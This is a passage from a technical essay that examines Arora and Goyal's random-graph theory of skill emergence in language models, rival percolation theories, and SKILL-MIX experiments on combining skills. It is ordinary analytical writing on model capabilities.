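*Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* (Chen and Arora, 2024), a set of lecture slides on the theory, puts the excess loss below 0.1 for models with over a billion parameters and about 64 billion training tokens. But the 2022 formula gives 0.74 for a billion parameters and that many tokens, enough for every passage to fail. An excess loss of 0.1 would allow 20 percent of passages to fail, and Theorem 8 would then limit the error rate to 56 percent for most skills.

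Chen and Arora rightly describe the result as a minimum guaranteed competence, which real models may exceed. But if that minimum is at or near zero, the theorem can't explain the competence of a model of Chinchilla's size. An explanation would have to show that real errors are spread over skills more evenly than in the worst case, which the theorem doesn't show.

### How many skills a passage needs

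The guarantee depends heavily on k, which is hard to determine. In the solutions that Moayeri and colleagues collected, GPT-4o took 202,000 steps over 46,000 questions, with one skill per step, or about 4.4 skills per question. *SkillEval* (2026), another method for profiling models by skill, instructs its annotating model to list two to four skills per question, so the researchers partly choose k. The skill labels also vary. On 2,470 mathematics and science questions, two runs given only the question produced lists of skills with an overlap of 0.73, where 1 means identical wording. When the annotating model was also given the solution, the overlap with the question-only list dropped to 0.37.

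A passage in Arora and Goyal's sense runs from a paragraph to a few pages and probably needs more skills than an exam question, especially if small pieces of world knowledge count. But the theory doesn't specify how finely to divide skills. Listing "arithmetic" as one skill gives a different value of k, the number of skills a text needs, than listing addition, carrying and place value separately, and therefore different guarantees for the same text.

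Because a larger k gives a better guarantee at the same θ, Arora and Goyal expect complex text, such as college textbooks, to teach skills more effectively than primary-school text. They make this conditional on errors falling equally fast on both kinds of text, but a passage that needs more skills gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model misapplies each skill independently 1.3 percent of the time, it fails on 10 percent of passages that need eight skills and on 19 percent of those that need sixteen. Theorem 8 then gives 31 percent for the simpler text and 43 percent for the harder one, which reverses the prediction. Testing the prediction would require measuring how errors fall on texts of different difficulty, and Arora and Goyal knew of no scaling-law study that had separated texts this way.

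### Whether skills mix at random

The argument for random mixing is that the same skill appears in very different contexts. People use ambiguous pronouns when they write about football, surgery and tax law, so a sample of passages that require pronoun resolution will also require a wide range of other skills. In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024), Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at Microsoft Research who was not involved in the work, said the theory's assumptions "are not crazy by any means".

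Winograd's sentence also illustrates the case against random mixing. City councils, permits and demonstrations tend to appear together, so a passage that requires knowledge of permits is far more likely than a random passage to require knowledge of councils, and far less likely to require knowledge of surgery. General skills such as handling pronouns may mix almost at random, but knowledge of the world clusters by topic.

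Suppose the eight skills of each passage cluster into two bundles of four, and the skills in a bundle always appear together. All four then have the same error rate, so each bundle acts as a single skill and k is effectively 2. With θ = 0.1, the exact limit on the error rate for 80 percent of skills rises from 23 to 35 percent, and Theorem 8 gives no limit. If all eight come as one bundle, k is 1 and the limit is 50 percent, the same as with plain averaging. Partial clustering should fall in between. So for individual skills, the exact limit weakens gradually as skills cluster, and it is never worse than the limit from averaging.

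Some evidence suggests that real skills cluster strongly. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tagged chatbot instructions with the skills they require and linked skills that occur together. They sorted this network into a hierarchy of groups with many links inside and few between, and they describe skill combinations as long-tailed, with a few common ones and many rare ones. They then had a language model write 4,000 training examples from combinations that were close together in the hierarchy. Meta's Llama-3-8B Instruct scored 36.3 on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, after training on these examples, compared with 30.8 after training on the same number built from random pairs. They attribute the difference to random pairs often producing incoherent instructions. If so, people seldom write text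 that needs such pairs, contrary to the mixing assumption. The evidence is indirect, because chatbot instructions are not ordinary text and the two sets of examples differed in more than their skill combinations.

Skills can also depend on each other. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) identified sets of skills, in both synthetic and real data, where training on one skill reduces the data a model needs to learn another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters during training. They tested the models on 53 simple tasks and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as putting a verb into its *-ing* form and then into capitals. The models mostly reached a set accuracy on a chained task after reaching it on the task's components.

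Skills can be learned in a particular order even if text mixes them at random, because random mixing concerns only which skills a passage requires. But if one skill contains another, every passage that needs the larger skill also needs the smaller one, so the draws are no longer independent. For example, writing a verb's *-ing* form in capitals requires producing that form first. A model that cannot produce the form will fail with or without the capitals. If a model cannot capitalise the form, that failure will also count against its skill at producing it. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) builds dependence into the theory by arranging skills in levels with prerequisites, although it still links the skills within each level at random.

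### Common and rare skills

The basic theorem falsely assumes that all skills are equally common. Arora and Goyal remove this assumption by replacing each skill with a number of identical copies proportional to its frequency. Drawing uniformly from the copies is then the same as drawing the originals according to their frequency. Allowing some passages to count more than others is harder, because copies of a passage would all need the same k skills and would not be independent draws. Instead, they sort passages into classes of similar weight and show that the worst case spreads the lopsidedness evenly over the classes. The condition on α, β, k and θ stays the same.

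"80 percent of skills" now refers to skills weighted by how often text needs them. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and the tenth most common appears a tenth as often as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on. The most common 1,400 or so then make up 80 percent of the total weight, so a guarantee for 80 percent could leave out the other 8,600. With k = 8, a model could fail on every passage that needs any of the 1,200 rarest skills and still fail on only a tenth of all passages. When all skills were equally common, that number was 131 instead of 1,200.

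Arora and Goyal conclude that frequent skills will tend to reach competence sooner than rare ones. Their theorem is consistent with this, since rare skills can lag far behind without much effect on the total, but it doesn't prove that they do. Proving it would require an assumption about the order in which models learn.

### Several kinds of text

Real text also varies in its mixture of skills, so Arora and Goyal divide it into clusters, such as everyday writing, science and finance. The clusters draw on a common set of skills, but each passage belongs to only one cluster. The theorem applies within each cluster, and the overall loss is the average of the clusters' losses, weighted by their size. They write that a fall in the overall loss will drive emergence within individual clusters, but that their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls in any one of them.

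A small cluster might not improve at all, just as a model could halve its overall excess loss and still handle ambiguous pronouns as badly as before. In that case, the theorem would guarantee nothing new about the skills in that cluster.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) observed something like this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into educational web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the training text, and its recall began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, training the model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times made almost no difference. Larger models crossed the threshold at smaller shares. The loss on the biographies showed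 the same threshold, so the effect isn't just a product of strict scoring.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model that minimises its total loss stores whatever reduces that loss most, so it stores patterns from the much larger body of web text instead of scattered facts about individuals until the model is big enough or the facts are common enough. Invented biographies are an extreme case, since knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict anyone else's. But the researchers saw the same kind of threshold when they added exercises on calculating the slope of a line to a collection of mathematical text, even though the model could learn a general method for solving them.

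A cluster benefits more from progress elsewhere when it shares more skills with other text. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, assume that different kinds of text share their most common skills but have separate rare ones, which compete for the model's capacity. Arora and Goyal instead assume that all clusters draw on the same skills. On 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 kinds of text, a formula based on Dai and Zheng's assumption predicted the loss on each kind with an average error of 1.5 percent. The best purely empirical formula they tried had an error of 2.2 percent and more adjustable constants. The result favours the view that common skills are shared and rare ones are separate, although Dai and Zheng measured only losses and not the skills themselves.

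How developers split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data also matters, because training a bigger model on less text may speed up progress in one cluster of skills and slow it down in another. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets to find the best split. Larger models worked better for factual knowledge, and more data worked better for programming. Part of the difference came from how much relevant text the training mixture contained. But when they varied the mixture at the smallest budget, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code when each had an equal share of relevant text. Such measurements could supply the rates that Arora and Goyal's theory lacks, with a separate scaling law for each cluster instead of one law for all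 text.

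## Combinations of skills: gradual gain or threshold

The guarantee so far covers only single skills. Arora and Goyal also claim that competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills, and that a model can therefore become good at combinations that never occurred in its training text. They define competence on a combination, much like competence on a single skill, as the share of passages needing all the skills in the combination on which the model answers correctly. A combination can have at most k skills, because each passage needs only k.

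### Joining passages

To extend Theorem 8 from skills to combinations, Arora and Goyal randomly divide the test passages into groups of k' and join each group into one long passage that keeps all its comprehension questions. Each joined passage needs k' × k randomly drawn skills, which they regroup into k random combinations of k' skills. A joined passage is therefore linked to k combinations, just as an original passage is linked to k skills, so the theorem applies unchanged.

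The model fails on a joined passage if it gets any of the questions wrong, so it fails more often than on a single passage, and its average loss is k' times as high. Corollary 13 states that if scaling reduces the loss per passage from δ to δ/k', a joined passage has the same average loss that a single passage had before, and combinations of k' skills get the guarantee that single skills used to have.

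In the earlier example with k = 8, a model that failed on 10 percent of passages had a failure rate of at most 31 percent for 80 percent of skills. If a larger model fails on only 5 percent of passages, at most 10 percent of joined pairs of passages contain a failure, so the same 31 percent limit holds for 80 percent of pairs of skills. The limit extends to combinations of four skills when the model fails on 2.5 percent of passages, and to combinations of eight when it fails on 1.25 percent.

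Each tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves the excess loss and so doubles the size of the skill combinations covered. Going from single skills to combinations of eight takes three such increases, or about a million times the compute, so "almost as fast" is true only if one counts in factors of ten.

### Ten thousand skills, eight at a time

Arora and Goyal illustrate the claim with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10^10 tokens, roughly the amount used for models like GPT-2. After three tenfold increases in data, to 10^13 tokens, the model should be proficient in most combinations of eight skills.

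There are 10^32 ways to choose eight skills in order from 10,000, or about 2.5 × 10^27 if the order doesn't matter. If passages are 100 tokens long, 10^13 tokens make 10^11 passages, and with k = 8 each contains just one combination of eight. Training can therefore have covered at most one combination in 2.5 × 10^16. (The paper's own check compares 10^32 with 10^18 instead of 10^13, which understates the gap.)

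Arora and Goyal call this "slingshot generalization". In ordinary learning theory, a learner needs examples of a task to become good at it. Here each combination of skills is a separate task, and the model has seen examples of almost none of them. They contrast the result with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", whose abilities were all present somewhere in the training text. A model competent at even a tenth of the combinations would be able to handle many that were absent from its training text.

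The example assumes that the smaller model is good at single skills, but Corollary 13 compares guaranteed competence, not observed competence. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the 2022 formula gives an excess loss of 1.10 nats at 10^10 tokens and 0.14 nats at 10^13, which is the eightfold fall the example requires. But with one question per passage, a model with an excess loss of 1.10 nats could fail on every passage, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its single skills. Corollary 13 gives the larger model only the same guarantee for combinations of eight skills, so it guarantees nothing about those either.

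### What a joined passage tests

The joining step also has a gap, because the joined passages may be unrelated. If Winograd's sentence about the councilmen is in one passage and a football report is in the next, the joined passage requires knowledge of permits and of the offside rule. The proof can then count the two as a combination, although no sentence uses both. A model that answers all the questions has read two unrelated texts correctly, which is no evidence that it can use the two skills together.

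Randomly chosen combinations often include skills from different passages. If two passages are joined and their 16 skills are paired at random, 53 percent of the pairs, on average, combine skills from both passages. With eight joined passages, only about one in 550 million random groups of eight skills comes entirely from a single passage. Arora, Goyal and colleagues note in a follow-up paper, *Skill-Mix* (2023), that the theory never had to specify what combining skills means.

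Requiring both skills in a pair to come from the same passage closes the gap for pairs. Two joined passages still supply eight pairs, four from each, so Theorem 8 still applies. But joining is then unnecessary, because applying the theorem directly to single passages with four pairs each gives a better bound. If a model fails on 5 percent of passages, the direct method limits the error rate to 21 percent for 80 percent of pairs, compared with 31 percent by joining. However, a passage several pages long may need two skills in different paragraphs, so it is still unclear what counts as combining them.

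### The average over combinations

For combinations of up to k skills, a simpler argument avoids both joining and Theorem 8. Adding k − k' random skills to a random combination of k' skills gives a set of k random skills, and the theory generates every passage from such a set. The average error rate over combinations of k' skills therefore equals the share of passages on which the model fails, whatever k' is and whichever passages fail. A model that fails on 5 percent of passages has an average error rate of 5 percent on single skills, on pairs and on combinations of eight.

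On average, then, combinations improve exactly as fast as single skills, but only because of how the theory defines competence. The passages it uses to test pronoun resolution also need seven other skills, so they need as many skills as the passages it uses to test a combination of eight that includes pronoun resolution. A model therefore has no easier test of single skills on which it could do better.

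The table compares the limits for a model that fails on 5 percent of passages when k = 8. The averaging limit again comes from Markov's inequality.

| Skills in the combination | Average error rate | Limit for 80% of combinations, by averaging | Limit for 80% of combinations, by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 5% | 25% | 56% |
| 8 | 5% | 25% | 98% |

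Joining is still better when the guarantee has to cover nearly all combinations. For 95 percent of pairs, it gives a limit of 68 percent, while averaging gives none. But averaging is more useful for the example with 10,000 skills, where Corollary 13 gives no guarantee at an excess loss of 0.14 nats. That loss allows at most 27 percent of passages to fail, so average competence on combinations of eight skills must be at least 73 percent.

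### The premise about unseen combinations

The surprising part of the conclusion comes from the scaling law rather than the averaging, which is simple. Researchers measure the scaling law on held-out text, which the model has not trained on. If skills mix at random, nearly every held-out passage requires a combination of eight skills that never appeared in the training text. If errors also rise and fall with excess loss, a falling loss on held-out text means that the model is getting better at unseen combinations.

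So the theory assumes that models generalize to new combinations of skills and doesn't explain how they do it. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this, describing the scaling laws as quantifying a strong inductive bias, meaning a tendency to learn patterns that carry over to new cases. They show that a routine measurement of loss may already contain evidence of such generalization.

How much generalization it shows depends on the mixing assumption. Suppose the 10,000 skills fall into 100 topics of 100 skills each, and every passage draws all eight of its skills from one topic. The table gives the average number of times each possible combination would occur in 10^11 training passages.

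| Skills in the combination | Occurrences if all skills mix at random | Occurrences if skills mix only within topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56,000 | 5.7 million |
| 3 | 34 | 350,000 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 18,000 |
| 6 | 0.000000002 | 23 |
| 8 | Practically 0 | 0.005 |

Pairs and triples are familiar in either case, so only larger combinations can show slingshot generalization. With topics, most combinations of eight skills are still new, but any six of the eight have occurred together about 23 times. Adding two skills to a familiar six is a much smaller step than combining eight that have hardly ever occurred together. Real text probably lies between the two columns, and the long-tailed distribution of skill combinations that Wei, Du and colleagues found in chatbot instructions suggests that it is some way from the first.

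A learner can in principle master a huge number of combinations after training on a small fraction of them. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, considered tasks made of T steps with D possible operations at each step, which gives D^T tasks. They proved that a suitable learner needs only D ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks, with unlimited examples of each. Given some demonstrations of a new task, it identifies all the steps with a probability of at least 98 percent. For D = 10,000 and T = 8, that is about 160,000 training tasks out of 10^32. This is enough because the learner only has to see each operation at each step, not every sequence of operations.

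That learner gets the output of every step. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to apply sequences of functions such as sorting letters or extracting vowels. Models trained only on final outputs scored close to zero on new sequences, unless the overall effect matched that of a sequence from training. Ordinary text shows some intermediate steps and leaves out others, so we can't infer from either result how far real language models generalize. Still, falling loss on held-out text doesn't by itself show that models handle all kinds of new combinations.

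### Learning one unfamiliar skill at a time

Other theories start from a similar graph and predict a threshold. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong assume that every skill is equally common and that the number of skills in a text follows a Poisson distribution with mean c.

Liao and colleagues' simplest learner starts with no skills. It learns a skill only from a text that contains no other unfamiliar skill, and from then on recognises it in every text. It goes through the same texts repeatedly, because each newly learned skill may leave another text with just one unfamiliar skill. The mathematics comes from work on error-correcting codes, some of which recover missing symbols in the same way.

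Let R be the number of training texts per skill, and q the share of skills still unlearned when the learner can make no more progress. For a very large number of skills, their equations reduce to

q = exp(−cR e^(−cq))

The inner term, e^(−cq), is the probability that all the other skills in a text are familiar. A skill appears in cR texts on average, so cR e^(−cq) is the average number of texts that can teach it. The outer exponential is the probability that no text can teach the skill. The learner fails on a new text if it lacks any of the skills that text needs, which happens with probability 1 − e^(−cq).

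This equation produces a jump whenever c is greater than about 2.7. With an average of five skills per text, the failure rate on new texts drops from about 98 percent to less than 0.01 percent as the number of training texts per skill passes 2.5. Below this threshold, the learner gains nothing from most texts because they contain several unfamiliar skills. Once the threshold is passed, each skill it learns makes more texts useful, until it has learned nearly all the skills.

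Liao and colleagues place the threshold at about 1 text per skill for c = 3, 1.5 for c = 4 and 2.5 for c = 5. Solving the equation for larger c gives about 18 for c = 8 and 460,000 for c = 20. The threshold is lower for a learner that can learn two unfamiliar skills from the same text, at about 0.5 texts per skill for c = 4 and 0.6 for c = 5.

Nobody knows the right value of c for real text, or how many unfamiliar skills a language model can learn from one passage, so we can't use the theory to predict when a real model's skills should jump. With 10,000 skills and c = 8, the threshold would come after about 180,000 texts, a tiny part of any modern training run. Having more skills per text strengthens Arora and Goyal's guarantee but enormously delays the threshold for this learner, because it learns nothing from a text with many unfamiliar skills.

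The learner also links two learned skills if some training text needs both. A "giant component", a connected cluster that contains a substantial share of all skills, forms when c²Rζ exceeds 1, where ζ is the share of skills learned. For c = 5, the cluster includes nearly all skills at the same threshold of 2.5 texts per skill. For c = 1, the learner acquires skills gradually, but a giant component appears only at about 1.5 texts per skill.

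When Liao and colleagues divide skills into classes that share texts, the classes have the same threshold, which may explain why several abilities appear together. They acknowledge that the theory is far from real training, in which a model can partly learn a skill, and that it leaves out the number of parameters.

### Linking skills through other skills

Nayak and Varshney, in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, account for model size by separating concepts from skills. A model learns concepts from text by the same one-at-a-time procedure, and it can hold a number of concepts proportional to its parameter count. Skills are built from concepts and arranged in levels with prerequisites, consistent with the order of learning that Liu and colleagues observed.

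Two skills at the same level become linked when enough different pairs of their concepts have appeared together in training texts and the model has all the prerequisites. Nayak and Varshney then assume that combining skills is transitive. If training text combines skill A with skill B, and skill B with skill C, the model can combine A with C even if no text combines them. A model can therefore combine any two skills connected by a chain of links of any length.

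Let S be the number of skills at a level and p the probability that two of them are linked. The share γ of skills in the giant component satisfies

γ = 1 − exp(−pSγ)

The exponential is the probability that a skill has no link to any skill in the component. When p is at most 1/S, so that skills average no more than one link each, the only solution is γ = 0. When p is above 1/S, a giant component appears and grows quickly as p increases. A task that needs m skills from the level succeeds if all of them are in the component, so its accuracy is at least γ^m. The table gives the values for several average numbers of links.

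| Average links per skill (pS) | Skills in the giant component | Minimum accuracy, 4 skills | Minimum accuracy, 8 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 95% |

In Nayak and Varshney's numerical example, each level has 1,000 skills, which make about 500,000 pairs. The threshold is at 500 linked pairs. With 1,500 links, or 0.3 percent of all pairs, the model can already combine at least 88 percent of the pairs. A small number of seen combinations thus makes a large set of unseen ones available, which is the kind of mechanism that Arora and Goyal's theory leaves out. But this depends entirely on transitivity, which Nayak and Varshney assume. Text often combines pronouns with football and pronouns with tax law, and it is far from obvious that this teaches a model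 to combine football with tax law.

An experiment with an artificial language gives some support to a related idea. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sentences that pair entities with properties, such as a man with being tall. Only entities and properties of the same class can be paired. The model sees some of the valid pairs and has to infer the others. If it infers them through chains of shared entities and properties, random graph theory predicts that a large cluster forms when the number of observed pairs reaches about the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 pairs.

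Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties. The models' accuracy at producing valid pairs began to rise after a number of training steps proportional to the square root of the number of properties, as predicted from the graph. Accuracy then rose gradually, with the logarithm of training time, instead of jumping to a high level. The models also had to put scrambled sentences back in order, which requires the same knowledge of valid pairs. They began to improve at this after a number of steps proportional to the number of properties to the power 3/2, which the researchers had not predicted from the graph and could not explain.

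Test scores can rise smoothly even when the skill graph has thresholds. Nayak and Varshney show that this can happen when a task draws on skills from many levels, each with its own threshold. If the levels fall into separate groups, average accuracy rises in stages with plateaus in between. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends the theory to step-by-step reasoning, modeled as a search through the skill graph. In the extended theory, longer reasoning can produce a jump even when performance has stopped improving with model size.

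### Why similar graphs give different results

All three theories use a graph that connects skills and texts at random, but for different purposes. Arora and Goyal take the overall failure rate from the scaling law and use the graph only to limit how unevenly failures can be spread across skills. In their theory, learning one skill never makes another easier to learn. When the loss falls smoothly, so does the average error rate across skills and their combinations.

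The other two theories include feedback. In Liao and colleagues' theory, each skill a model learns lets it learn from more texts. In Nayak and Varshney's, one new link can join two clusters of skills and make every combination between them available at once. Near the threshold, a little more text or a slightly larger model can therefore have a very large effect.

The theories also measure emergence differently. Nayak and Varshney point out that in Arora and Goyal's theory, emergence means an increase in the largest number of skills that a model can combine with an acceptable error rate. This number grows steadily with scale, from one to two, four and eight. Liao and colleagues plot failures against texts per skill, and Nayak and Varshney plot accuracy against model size, with the amount of data chosen to suit each model's size.

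The measured scaling law is evidence against a single threshold for all of language. If failures track excess loss, a fall in the failure rate from 98 percent to almost zero would appear as a sudden drop in the loss, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which fits over 400 models, is smooth. Feedback between skills could still exist if different skills reached their thresholds at different scales, so that many separate drops added up to a smooth curve. These drops would produce a power law only if they had the right sizes and spacing. Neither theory gives those sizes and spacing, because Liao and colleagues treat all skills in a class as equally common, and Nayak and Varshney derive only a lower limit on the excess loss.

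## Tests of combining skills in trained models

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that models can combine more skills at once as they grow, including skills that never occurred together in their training text. Dingli Yu, Arora, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Skill-Mix* by asking chatbots to write very short texts that use several skills picked at random.

### The SKILL-MIX task

The test draws on 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring (raising an irrelevant point to distract from a question) and folk physics (everyday knowledge of how objects behave). Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so every model's training data should include it. The test also uses 100 topics that are uncommon in print but not obscure, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. The researchers published only ten skills and ten topics, to stop developers from training models for the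 test.

The prompt defines each skill, gives an example of it, and limits the answer to one sentence fewer than the number of skills. The model may then revise its answer once. In one case, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, folk physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most cases). It wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the duel a "dance with steel" and says victory is as certain as an object's fall. He says he must be nimble because most duellists of his renown are, and that only uneven ground could explain a defeat. The researchers took over seven minutes on each four-skill question they tried themselves.

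A text earns one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. A second model, usually GPT-4, grades each text three times and takes the majority result. The main score is the share of combinations that earn full marks. Each tested model writes three texts per combination and only the best one counts, so a score of 36 percent means a single attempt succeeds between 12 and 36 percent of the time.

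### Results for the models of 2023

The table gives the percentage of combinations that received full marks from GPT-4. The number before each slash follows the original rules, and the number after it follows the harshest rules, which give no point for a skill that the text mentions by name and leave out the 17 most common skills. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
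|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22 / 6 | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 | – | – |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 28 / 22 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42 / 38 | 22 / 6 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 0 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 / 40 | 20 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 4 / 0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 / 95 | 68 / 66 | 52 / 48 | 36 / 12 | 29 / 8 |

Newer models have long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are useful for testing the theory but not for judging current chatbots.

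Some models relied on naming a skill instead of using it. Asked to show folk physics, Xwin wrote that the Ottoman Empire's strength "relied on its innovative use of folk physics". When skills mentioned by name no longer earned points, GPT-3.5's score fell from 20 to 10 percent for three skills and from 8 to 1 percent for four. GPT-4's scores fell by only five and seven percentage points, respectively.

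Meta's three Llama-2 models are the fairest test of the prediction about size because they share their training text. According to the 2022 formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters on their 2 trillion tokens lowers the excess loss from 0.33 to 0.23 nats. In Arora and Goyal's theory, that lets a model combine about 1.4 times as many skills. The scores fit this slow rise, since the largest model does much better than the smallest at combining two skills but hardly better at combining three. But with only three models and scores this close to zero, the results would fit many other theories too.

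Arora and Goyal's theory describes models trained only to predict text, whereas chatbots are also trained to follow instructions. Xwin and Llama-2-70B-Chat are both built on Llama 2, yet Xwin got full marks on 22 percent of three-skill combinations and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 2 percent. Xwin had apparently been trained on GPT-4's output, which may have raised its score because GPT-4 was also the grader. However, Xwin also scored higher when Llama-2-70B did the grading, by 67 to 47 percent. Training after pretraining can therefore affect the score far more than a tenfold change in size.

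Scores also fall with the number of skills partly because a text has to show every one of them. The share of requested skills that GPT-4 showed fell only slightly, from 88 percent in three-skill texts to 84 percent in six-skill texts. But if each of six skills succeeds independently 84 percent of the time, all six succeed only 35 percent of the time, which is not far above GPT-4's score of 29 percent. In Arora and Goyal's theory, average competence doesn't depend on how many skills are combined, so SKILL-MIX scores don't measure competence in their sense.

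### Whether the combinations were new

A model might do well by repeating combinations from its training text. To see how far this could explain GPT-4's scores, Yu and colleagues estimated how often the combinations occur in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens and fewer than 50 billion sentences. They had GPT-4 judge whether random three-sentence passages showed a given skill or topic, and they excluded skills found in at least 5 percent of passages. From more than 2,000 samples for skills and 8,000 for topics, they concluded that the average remaining skill appears in at most 1.44 percent of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22 percent.

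If p is the frequency of skills, t the frequency of topics and L the number of sentences, and if skills and topics occur independently, then a combination of n skills with a topic occurs on average at most

p^n × t × L

times. For five skills this is 0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or 0.068. The bound allows for some skills being more common than others, because for a given average frequency the total is largest when all are equally common.

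| Skills | Occurrences per combination, with topic | Occurrences per combination, any topic | GPT-4's score, harshest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 2,150 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.068 | 31 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 8% |

Training text of this size can contain at most 6.8 percent of the combinations of five skills and a topic. A model that could handle only combinations it had seen would score at most that, but GPT-4 scored 12 percent. At least 43 percent of its successes therefore used combinations absent from the training text, and for six skills at least 99 percent did. For four skills, the calculation can't establish that any successes used new combinations, because the text could contain every combination several times.

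The novelty of the combinations depends heavily on the topic. If the topic is ignored, each set of five skills could have occurred up to 31 times, so GPT-4's training data may have included all of them in texts about other subjects. This matters less if knowledge of a topic, such as beekeeping, counts as a skill, as Arora and Goyal's theory permits.

The result for five skills has other weaknesses. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and the bound would exceed 12 percent if the data contained more than about 2.1 trillion tokens. The estimate also uses three-sentence passages, although a five-skill answer may have four sentences. If frequencies grow in proportion to length, the bound rises to 38 percent. The result for six skills holds in both cases. Its bound would reach GPT-4's 8 percent only with about 98 trillion tokens, and allowing for five-sentence answers raises it only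 to 3.5 percent.

Yu and colleagues could check only pairs of skills for independence. Clustered skills would occur together more often than the formula allows, but many of the extra occurrences would repeat the same combinations.

The number of successes is also small. The harsher scores seem to be calculated from the original 100 combinations, minus those containing a common skill. On average, that would leave about 39 combinations of five skills and 32 of six, so GPT-4 would have succeeded on about five of the five-skill combinations and two or three of the six-skill ones. Five successes are too few to establish a rate above 6.8 percent, but two or three are enough to establish one above 0.1 percent, provided the grader scored them correctly.

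### How reliable the grades are

Language models can be lenient graders. Llama-2-70B gave its own chat version full marks on 47 percent of three-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 2 percent. The researchers checked samples by hand and judged GPT-4 the more accurate grader.

They also asked five language researchers to mark five of GPT-4's four-skill texts. On each point, worth 0 or 1, GPT-4's mark differed from the researchers' average by 0.257 on average. The researchers' marks had an average standard deviation of 0.261, so GPT-4 was about as close to the consensus as a typical researcher. This spread also means the researchers often disagreed about whether a text showed a skill. They were stricter than the models about whether a text made sense.

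Even rare grading errors could account for GPT-4's entire score on combinations of six skills. If a grader wrongly passed 3 percent of the texts that should fail, almost 9 percent of combinations would look solved, because each combination has three texts. But under the harshest rules, the grader used for GPT-4 gave no other model full marks on any combination of four or more skills. It evidently passed few of those models' texts wrongly, although their texts were probably easier to reject.

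If the grades are right, GPT-4 could use some combinations of skills that its training text did not contain, as Arora and Goyal predict. This doesn't establish their explanation, because SKILL-MIX measures neither the loss nor how skills mix in text, and Nayak and Varshney's theory also predicts success on unseen combinations, by a different mechanism. SKILL-MIX also tests whether models can write a text with given skills, while Arora and Goyal's theory is about answering questions on a passage.

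### Teaching models to combine skills

An experiment that changes the mixture of skills in training text comes closer to testing the explanation. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) used 53 literary and rhetorical skills from SKILL-MIX for training and held out the other 48, such as logic, common sense and theory of mind. They fine-tuned two chatbots (trained them further on a small set of examples), then tested them on combinations of the held-out skills with new topics.

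GPT-4 wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only those with full marks, which were 63 percent of the two-skill texts and 36 percent of the three-skill texts. These rates were far below GPT-4's best-of-three scores on SKILL-MIX. The final set had 4,077 texts with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The held-out skills appeared only in the single-skill texts, so the models had examples of each skill but none that combined the held-out ones.

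The table gives the percentage of held-out combinations with full marks, again counting the best of three texts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on texts with | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | No fine-tuning | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | 1 skill | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | 1 or 2 skills | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| | 1, 2 or 3 skills | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No fine-tuning | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
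| | 1 skill | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| | 1 or 2 skills | 85 | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| | 1, 2 or 3 skills | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

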